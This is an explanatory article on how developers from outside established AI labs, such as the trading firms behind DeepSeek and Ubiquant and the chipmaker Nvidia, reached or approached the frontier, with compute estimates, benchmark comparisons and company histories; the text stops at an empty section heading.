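# Newcomers from other industries at the frontier of AI development

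## What counts as the frontier, and who counts as a newcomer

On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the largest maker of chips for artificial intelligence (AI), fell by almost 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of the company's value. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) traced the selloff to V3 and R1, two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a trading firm.

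DeepSeek belongs to a wider group of developers that includes trading firms, chipmakers, cloud providers, a food-delivery company, volunteer collectives and state institutes. All have trained large AI models, and some of those models came close to the best of their day. Much of the oversight of advanced AI developed around a few well-known laboratories, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so it matters how outsiders reach the frontier and who notices. People who study the field define both "frontier" and "newcomer" differently, so whether a given developer counts as a newcomer at the frontier depends on the definitions used.

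### How developers make a large language model

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token in a text trillions of tokens long. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

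Post-training makes the base model useful. DeepSeek's technical report on its April 2026 model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes one version. For each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, the company trained a separate specialist from the base model, first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. It then used distillation, training a single model to match the outputs of all the specialists. Post-training can also produce models, such as R1, that use extra computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these "reasoning systems".

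All of this takes large numbers of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384. By July 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had installed 100,000 at one site in Memphis. Leading training runs usually last two to four months and need engineers who can keep the machines working. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour. A company that already has chips, data or such engineers, for whatever reason, has part of what it needs.

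Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Most of the others let customers use their models only through the developer's own servers. Open weights help outsiders judge a newcomer because they can test its model without the developer's permission. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4, it ran its own copy of the model on cloud chips.

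### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb gives it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from two steps. To make a prediction, the program does two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. Only active parameters count, because a mixture-of-experts model doesn't use most of its parameters on any one token.

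A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and 10 trillion training tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If all 500 billion parameters were active, it would take ten times as much compute. An H100-class chip has a theoretical peak of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and real training runs achieve 20% to 60% of that. At 40%, 2,000 such chips would train the model in about 43 days.

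The rule works well for such a crude method. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from it and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. For DeepSeek V4, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 3% below the 10²⁵ at which European law presumes a model to be among the most capable. The rule alone cannot show whether the model reaches that threshold, because a 6% error could change the answer and because the rule leaves out post-training and the extra computation that very long texts require.

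Compute estimates are far less certain for developers that disclose little. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of more than 3,600 models, explains its methods in *Estimation*. It grades each record as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or about 30. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 rests on secondhand reporting. In other cases, Epoch estimates a model's compute from its test scores. It warns against using those estimates to study how compute relates to scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

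### Three ways to draw the frontier

Frontier means the set of most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The trouble lies in measuring "most capable".

One approach defines the frontier by training compute. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out, so the threshold rises as developers train larger models. Compute is a practical measure for lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an outsider can check it against the chips used. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability.

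A more direct approach is to compare test scores. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. The two approaches can give completely different results, as these figures from Epoch show.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
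|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

R1 and Grok 3 came out within a month of each other and scored about the same on the index, but Grok 3 used nearly ninety times as much compute. It was the first model that Epoch AI estimated above 10²⁶ FLOP, while R1 used a fifth of what GPT-4 had used two years earlier. So by compute, xAI was at the frontier and DeepSeek was far behind. The estimates are rough, but even if R1 used three times its estimate and Grok 3 only a tenth of its own, Grok 3 still used about three times as much. The score comparison is less reliable than the compute comparison, because R1 was a reasoning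 system and the Grok 3 that Epoch scored was a beta release.

The gap can also be measured by how long ago the leaders had a model this good. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model then available and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, give or take a point. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and never fell below four. A quicker method is to divide the difference in scores by the rate at which the top score rises. Epoch finds that the top score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so R1, which scored about 3 points below OpenAI's o1 of December 2024, was a little under three months behind. The two methods can thus give different lags from the same index.

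Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier also vary with the tests used. DeepSeek's own report put V4 roughly 3 to 6 months behind the best models in reasoning, while CAISI put it about 8 months behind overall. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. V4 scored 90% on public science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished set of programming tasks written by CAISI, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, which makes its estimate more credible. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern for open-weight models generally, which were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so private tests deserve more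 weight.

The lag also varies by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model in cyber skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put it only 3.4 months behind on one firm's commercial index. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the same firm's index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01). But K3 scored 32% on CAISI's test of writing software exploits, while GPT-5.5, released in April, had scored 41% in the GLM-5.2 assessment. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to reducing all this to one "distance", and the objection is fair. Months are still the easiest unit for comparing cases from different years, as long as each figure is reported with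 the test used.

People often use "frontier" more loosely. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed DeepSeek V4 among seven frontier models in May 2026, two weeks after CAISI had estimated that it was 8 months behind the frontier. CAISI itself has written of a Chinese "domestic frontier" and a "global open-weight model frontier", and a developer can lead either one while trailing the best models worldwide.

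### Who is a newcomer

A newcomer is a developer whose organisation, parent or founding resources came from outside the established AI laboratories. An incumbent is a developer that was already recognised as a frontier laboratory when the newcomer appeared. Both labels depend on the date. DeepSeek was a newcomer in 2024, but by the time of Sexton's 2026 list it was part of the frontier that later arrivals had to catch up with.

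Newcomers differ mainly in what they did before, which doesn't show how close they came to the frontier. A trading firm has money, programmers and sometimes a stock of accelerators. Chipmakers and cloud providers make or rent out the equipment that training needs. Delivery, phone, rocket and oil companies bring revenue and data from less related industries. Volunteer collectives have no product to sell and usually borrow their chips. State institutes spend public money. One of them is the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, whose 2023 model Falcon-40B scored 103.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with about 126 for GPT-4 at the time.

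Several classifications are open to dispute. xAI looks like an ordinary AI start-up because it has built AI models since its founding in 2023 and hired its first researchers from established laboratories. But its founding resources came from an industrialist who ran a car company and a rocket company, and few start-ups could have assembled 100,000 accelerators in their second year. It therefore counts as a newcomer by its resources but not by its staff. Alibaba looks like a newcomer because its parent business is online shopping and cloud computing, but it had employed AI researchers for years before its Qwen models drew notice abroad. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, is harder still to classify. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, outside the established laboratories, but they already worked in AI, so it serves better as a comparison than as a newcomer from another industry.

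These choices affect the results. Counting xAI and the cloud providers as newcomers makes the group look numerous and rich, while excluding them leaves much of the evidence coming from DeepSeek. A finding is weak if it holds only when the disputed cases are included.

### Unexpected to whom

"Nobody saw it coming" can mean that a developer was unknown to specialists, to the press and investors, or to regulators. These groups can learn of a developer at very different times, as they did with DeepSeek. Its coding model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had been free to download since June 2024, V3 since 26 December and R1 since 20 January, so researchers who followed open-weight models had months of notice. Nusca's *DeepSeek* (2025), written the morning after Nvidia's shares crashed, mentioned that *Fortune* had also covered the company the week before. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market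 cap*, citing *Forbes*, described the crash as the largest one-day loss for any company in history. A crash like that shows when investors acted on the news, though some of them had surely read it earlier.

Regulators' knowledge is the hardest to establish, because officials can follow a company without saying so. Published tests and legal filings show only that they knew of it by a certain date. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced an evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1's release. CAISI published its results for V4 about a week after that model's release. NIST cannot license or forbid a model, so these dates are only a proxy for when a regulator with those powers would have known.

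### What to ask of each case

The same five questions apply to every newcomer. What chips, data, money and staff did it have before it set out to build a general-purpose model? What was the first public sign of its intention, such as a chip purchase, a research paper or a small early model? What was its first competitive model, meaning the first to score near the leaders in tests? How far behind the leaders was it at that date, and by whose test? What happened to the newcomer afterwards?

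The first public sign needs the most care because it is easy to find once a company has succeeded. Many companies bought accelerators or published a small model and got no further. The same questions therefore have to be asked about developers that fell short, since a sign that is just as common among them does not help predict who will reach the frontier.

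## Case histories: trading firms

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. Liang Wenfeng, who had studied AI at Zhejiang University, founded the fund in 2015, and it began using machine learning in its trading in 2016. By 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, it managed about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion, and owned one of the largest collections of AI chips in China.

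### Chips before language models

Much of the public detail about those chips comes from *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with Liang in the Chinese business outlet Waves. High-Flyer had 100 accelerators in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, the year it set up an AI company. Its first large cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, held 1,100 accelerators and cost about 200 million yuan. Fire-Flyer 2, from 2021, held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and cost 1 billion yuan, roughly $150 million at the time.

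Liang said in the interview that pure trading would have needed only a few cards, and that curiosity about AI explained the rest. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had convinced him that progress would take a lot of compute. Liang was recruiting at the time and had reason to make the purchase sound far-sighted. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), the engineers' own account, supports him only in part. It says they designed the second cluster for deep learning in general, with models such as ResNet and BERT in mind. Those models classify images and analyse text, so the machine was for more than trading. But they have under a billion parameters each, and the engineers had to add faster links between the cards once large language models arrived. High-Flyer invested in AI early, but it did not design the cluster for the kind of model that later made it famous.

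The cluster was also cheap for its size. Nvidia's standard server, the DGX-A100, joins eight A100s with very fast links and has nine network adapters. High-Flyer bought A100s as ordinary plug-in cards and gave each server of eight cards a single adapter. It divided the network into two zones with few connections between them, which took 122 switches instead of the 1,320 the standard design would have needed. The system cost about half as much as Nvidia's design and used 40% less energy. Each card did 83% as much matrix arithmetic as the standard version, so High-Flyer got about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

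That comparison makes the design look slightly better than it is, because it tests arithmetic on single chips and not the design's weak point, the traffic between chips. After every batch of training data, the chips have to add together the parameter changes each has calculated. High-Flyer's engineers wrote software that did this addition on the servers' ordinary processors while the accelerators kept calculating. Their scheduler let at most one job at a time run across both zones. Other programs saved progress regularly and checked for failing hardware. An and colleagues also argue for owning a cluster rather than renting, because about two years of cloud fees would pay for a dedicated one.

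In the engineers' tests, each card managed 220 trillion operations a second. If training had achieved 40% of that, the cluster would have needed about 43 days to supply the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, the company's December 2024 model, and about nine months to supply the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for GPT-4. Slow links and small memories would have lengthened both runs. Still, by 2021 High-Flyer owned roughly enough raw computing power to train a model that came close to the best three years later, though nobody yet knew how to make so good a model with so little computation.

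### What anyone could read in 2023

High-Flyer began hiring people to work on language models at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. On 11 April 2023 it announced its plan to build large models, and in May it named the new company DeepSeek. The Waves interview appeared on 23 May, nineteen months before DeepSeek released V3.

The article was unusually informative. 于 gave the size and cost of both clusters and repeated a count by the magazine *Caijing* that at most five Chinese companies had more than 10,000 GPUs. High-Flyer was one of them, alongside famous technology companies. People in the industry commonly took 10,000 A100s as the minimum for training a large model from scratch, so the article concluded that High-Flyer had acquired the hardware needed to build its own ChatGPT before the big companies had. Liang said that the aim was general AI, starting with language models,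 that the money came from High-Flyer's research budget, and that he intended to publish most results.

Liang had talked to venture capitalists, but they wanted products and a quick exit and had doubts about paying for research. The interviewer told Liang that some people suspected a fund talking about AI was hyping the technology to draw attention to its real business. That suspicion was reasonable at the time of the interview in 2023, since DeepSeek had not yet released a model. Its first general model came out that November.

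### How V2 and V3 cut costs

DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, introduced most of the engineering that drew attention to V3. DeepSeek's hardware paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), describes both models. V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active for each token. V3 has 671 billion, with 37 billion active.

The savings in training come mainly from this mixture-of-experts design. Many layers of the network contain a large set of small sub-networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and V3 sends the token to the eight highest-scoring experts and to one shared expert that handles every token. V3 takes about 250 billion operations to train on one token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

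Routers tend to favour a few experts. If most tokens go to those experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 relies mainly on a simpler correction. Each expert *i* has a score *sᵢ* for the token and an adjustment *bᵢ*, and the router picks the experts with the highest *sᵢ* + *bᵢ*. After every training step, the program lowers *bᵢ* slightly if the expert received too many tokens and raises it if the expert received too few. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, and the weight of each expert's output still depends on *sᵢ* alone.

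Another change made the model cheaper to run. While it generates text, a language model keeps two sets of numbers for each earlier token, the keys and values, so that it need not recompute them. For long texts this cache fills the chip's memory. V2 and V3 first squeeze the model's internal description of the token, *h*, into a much shorter list, *c*, and rebuild the keys and values from that:

*c* = *W*₁*h*,  keys = *W*₂*c*,  values = *W*₃*c*

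The *W*s are grids of numbers that the model learns in training. Only *c* and a small extra key for the token's position have to stay in memory. V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a text of 100,000 tokens fills 7 gigabytes instead of 52. With more memory free on each chip, DeepSeek could serve more users at once.

V3 added savings that depended on knowing the hardware well. DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. It described V3 as the first demonstration of this on an extremely large model. The training ran on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China under US export controls, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had the chips exchange data for one batch while calculating on another, which eliminated almost all of the waiting.

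### What the $5.6 million covers

In the V3 report, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million by multiplying the hours its chips worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model released that January, uses the same method for the extra training that turned V3's base model into R1.

| Training stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
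|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1: further training | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The number of hours is believable. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by the pretraining hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second, or 34% of the chip's usual theoretical peak, which is an ordinary rate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to predict a similar figure, 2.5 million chip-hours, and concluded that V3 followed the known relationship between a model's size and its training cost.

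The omissions from the total matter more. According to the V3 report, it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. A price per chip-hour also does not cover salaries or the cost of assembling the training text. Post-training used the outputs of an internal R1 model, and the 5,000 hours do not include making that model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model with 32 billion parameters, gives an idea of how quickly trials add up. To choose one setting for one stage of post-training, its developers ran four versions on 256 chips each for 36 hours. This took almost 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what V3's table lists for all of its post-training.

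The $5.6 million figure also excludes most of what DeepSeek needed before it could train V3. Fire-Flyer 2 alone had cost more than 25 times as much, and DeepSeek also needed the newer chips that V3 ran on. Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, guessed in late 2024 that the company had more than 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, of which V3 used 2,048. Even if his guess was several times too high, most of DeepSeek's hardware was being used for something other than that training run. The figure is a fair estimate of the cost of renting chips for a single successful run, once years of research had shown how to do it, but it is far below the cost of reaching the frontier.

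### R1, and who had noticed

R1 brought DeepSeek closest to the leaders. The company began with V3's base model and an experiment, R1-Zero, in which it used reinforcement learning without first showing the model any worked examples. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked them, and training strengthened each answer according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

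advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. A correct answer therefore counts for more on a problem that the model usually fails than on an easy one. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training to make the answers readable and useful beyond mathematics.

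R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, compared with o1's 75.7%. It did much worse than o1 on obscure facts, scoring 30.1% to o1's 47.0%. On 24 January 2025, three days before Nvidia's shares crashed, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers.

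DeepSeek's rivals reacted long before the stock market did. In May 2024 DeepSeek priced V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens, about one-seventieth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, cut one of its prices five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Outside China, SemiAnalysis thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on the quality of DeepSeek's staff. In August the Fire-Flyer paper described plans for a new cluster aimed at mixture-of-experts language models. Competitors and specialists therefore had about eight months' notice of R1, and readers of Waves had twenty. These signs did not prove that DeepSeek would match o1, which OpenAI did not preview until September 2024.

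### What carried over from trading

High-Flyer's most important contribution to DeepSeek was money. Its profits paid for DeepSeek when venture capitalists hesitated, and in July 2024 Liang said he still had no plan to raise funds in the short term and that the shortage was of advanced chips. This funding let DeepSeek spend months on a new way of storing keys and values without having to show investors a product.

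The older chips also helped, though less directly than the story of the 10,000 A100s suggests. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, but it first tested R1's method on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model. By then it was using Fire-Flyer 2 for experiments, and the V3 table leaves out their cost.

Skill in running clusters is easier to trace, because nine of the 15 people who signed DeepSeek's paper on V3's hardware, including Liang, had also signed the Fire-Flyer paper. Zhao and colleagues present V3 as a continuation of that earlier work, and both designs save money by using two layers of network switches instead of the usual three. DeepSeek kept V3's slower H800s busy by hiding the traffic between chips, a problem High-Flyer's engineers had already faced in 2021 with their cheap cards.

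Traders' mathematical training is harder to credit for DeepSeek's success. High-Flyer lent DeepSeek some staff in the first months, but Liang filled the core technical posts mostly with new graduates and people a year or two out of university. Liang said the V2 team included nobody who had returned from abroad. High-Flyer had hired in the same way, and its founding team had no experience of quantitative trading. DeepSeek took from High-Flyer a habit of hiring for ability over experience, which a company in any industry could adopt.

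### DeepSeek in 2026

V4, released in April 2026, continued this work. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that for a text of a million tokens, the larger version needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as V3.2, the company's previous model. CAISI estimated that V4 trailed the leaders by about eight months, while R1 had trailed by under three months on Epoch AI's index.

DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash on 10 September, less than five months after its predecessor. It was the smallest of a new family, and the larger V4.1-Pro had not yet been released. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when processing input and 16 billion when generating output. The company rated it above the larger V4 model and began to phase out V4. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, noted that V4.1-Flash had the highest scores in DeepSeek's charts on tests of software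 engineering, cybersecurity and office automation, but trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on graduate-level science. Franzen (2026), in *VentureBeat*, reported that early outside tests pointed more to good value for money than to a clear lead in ability. Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*, reported that a faster version followed in October.

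DeepSeek's finances have changed more than its engineering. In June 2026 it closed its first round of outside funding, worth more than $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that Liang personally supplied a controlling share and that the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. According to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), Liang had repeatedly told investors that general AI was still the aim. By October DeepSeek had reportedly agreed a second round of about $15 billion, at a valuation of $75 billion before the new money. *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (Radar Digital), citing Reuters, reported that this round was not yet formally complete. There were also reports of a 2027 stock-market listing, on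 which DeepSeek had not commented by September.

The two rounds total about $22 billion, more than High-Flyer managed for its clients in 2021. High-Flyer's profits were enough to bring DeepSeek near the frontier in 2025, but DeepSeek evidently does not expect them to keep it there.

### Ubiquant and IQuest-Coder

Ubiquant, another large Chinese quantitative fund, had run its own cluster, Beiming, since 2020. In February 2025, a month after R1 came out, its researchers co-authored a paper that applied R1's kind of reinforcement learning to reasoning and reported reproducing the result, according to Caixin's *How China’s Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025). In January 2026, the fund released its own open-weight programming models, IQuest-Coder-V1, with up to 40 billion parameters, all of them active. Part of their training data shows how software projects change, with the code before a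 series of edits, the edits and the code afterwards.

The launch drew attention for the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model must fix so that the project's own tests pass. IQuest announced 81.4%, compared with 80.9% for Anthropic's much better-known Claude Opus 4.5. Two months later, the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 76.2%, or 26 fewer problems solved, and did not explain the change.

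Leaked answers are the most likely cause. Every problem in the test comes from a real project whose programmers later fixed it, and a copy of the project may still contain that fix in its Git history, the record of all changes to the code. A model that searches the history can copy the answer. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), the report on Ubiquant's next model, describes training on such tasks with all history after the starting point removed and attempts to fetch existing solutions blocked. That would be a natural precaution after such a leak, but neither report connects it with the lower score, so the explanation is an inference.

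Even 76.2% needs some care. The March report prints identical results for two different versions of the model on this test and on two others, while their scores elsewhere differ widely, which looks like a copying error. Taking the figure as correct, this is how the version behind the headline score compared with the leaders in the same report:

| Test | IQuest-Coder-V1 (40B Loop-Instruct) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
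|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 48.5 | 87.1 | 91.7 | 87.0 |

IQuest-Coder-V1 matched Google's and OpenAI's models at repairing software but fell far behind them on Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out long jobs by typing commands, and on the competition problems of LiveCodeBench. Another version, which reasons at length, scored 81.1 on LiveCodeBench but only 18.8 on Terminal-Bench. The report's opening chart combines that version's LiveCodeBench score with the first version's other scores, so no single model achieved all the results shown. IQuest-Coder-V1 was remarkably strong for its size at one kind of work, but it did not reach the frontier, which requires general ability.

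IQuest-Q1, from October 2026, is a more serious attempt, a general mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters (15 billion active) trained on 29 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four-fifths as much as V3's pretraining. It scored higher than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of office automation and bank customer service, and almost equalled them on graduate-level science. It trailed on most other tests, sometimes by a lot. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, it scored 39.2 against 54.9 for Opus 5, and on the latest Terminal-Bench it scored 22.7 against 53.9. The comparison omits DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released a month earlier. By then Ubiquant had become a competent maker of open-weight models, but it was still some way behind the leaders.

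Ubiquant had a cluster a year before Fire-Flyer 2, but its first notable language models came more than two years after DeepSeek's. Owning chips made both projects possible, but the timing depended on when each fund decided to build general models, which an observer could not have inferred from the clusters alone. Liang had decided by early 2023.

### Other trading firms

Most Chinese funds that took an interest in AI chose smaller projects than pretraining, the expensive stage of building a model. Caixin named High-Flyer and Ubiquant as the funds that paid for pretraining, and described others that adapt existing models to particular fields. Renaissance Era, a Beijing fund, worked with research institutions on biomedicine and had submitted to *Nature* a genetic hypothesis generated with AI. Baiont built tools for local businesses to use in production and research. Neither fund's project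 aimed at a general-purpose model, and both need far fewer chips than pretraining does.

According to Caixin, the funds took on this role because Chinese venture capital avoided risky AI research, leaving a gap, and because quantitative funds already employed people who worked with data and large amounts of computing. This explains why some funds were able to enter, but it does much less to explain why only two tried to train large models from scratch. Caixin's examples are also all funds with AI projects. A fund that bought thousands of accelerators and used them only for trading would not appear in such an article, though in 2021 it would have looked much like High-Flyer.

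## Case histories: chipmakers and cloud providers

High-Flyer had to buy its accelerators. Nvidia and Huawei design them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba rent them out through their cloud businesses. All five had published large language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They had better access to hardware than almost any other newcomer, yet most of them took years to build a model nearly as good as the leading ones.

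### Nvidia, from training software to Nemotron

Nvidia came to language models through software. In 2019 its researchers released Megatron-LM, a program for training models too large for a single chip. Much of the work in such a model consists of multiplying the input *X* by a large grid of numbers *A*, applying a simple function *f* to every entry of the result, and multiplying that by another grid *B*. Megatron gives one chip half of *A*'s columns and the matching half of *B*'s rows, and gives another chip the rest:

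*f*(*XA*)*B* = *f*(*XA*₁)*B*₁ + *f*(*XA*₂)*B*₂

Each chip computes its own term, and the chips exchange data only to add the terms. Nvidia's researchers used the method to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs. The company released the program for free, and even Huawei, its main Chinese rival in AI chips, cites it in the technical reports *Pangu Ultra* (2025) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025).

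In October 2021 Nvidia and Microsoft announced Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. They trained it on only 270 billion tokens, about half a token for each parameter. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that this was a poor use of compute. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it beat Megatron-Turing across a wide range of tests. By the rule of thumb, Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Megatron-Turing took 8.6 × 10²³.

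Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, on 9 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not far below GPT-4's, but GPT-4 was by then 15 months old. Nvidia compared the model mainly with other open-weight models and promoted it as a source of synthetic text for training. Over the next year, several of the company's main releases were versions of Meta's Llama with extra training.

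Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026, two years after Nemotron-4 340B despite its lower version number, and described it as its most capable model yet. The company had announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. These figures imply 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, about a third of what Nemotron-4 340B used.

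Artificial Analysis tested Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra before its release, in partnership with Nvidia, and published the results in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). Ultra scored 47.7 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. That made it the best American open-weight model, ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B at 39.2, but Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 53.9. The strongest closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 61, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. Gemma, with about one-eighteenth as many parameters as Ultra, scored a point higher on coding. Ultra solved only 3% of a set of research problems in physics.

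The model's main strength was speed. Nvidia claims in its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), that the model produces text 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on the same chips. But Nvidia ran its own model on its own serving software and the others on vLLM, a general-purpose program, so some of the advantage may come from the software. Outside measurements vary with the host. Artificial Analysis recorded over 400 tokens a second at one provider, while *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* gives about 183 at another. The Decoder reported more than 300 at a third, where comparable models from DeepSeek and Moonshot ran at 50 to 100.

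Nvidia had not released its next model family, Nemotron 4, by early December 2026. In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) reported that employees thought the largest model could be ready by late autumn. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027. Meanwhile, Moonshot had released the stronger Kimi K3, so Nvidia was probably further behind the best open-weight models than it had been in June.

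### Why a chipmaker gives models away

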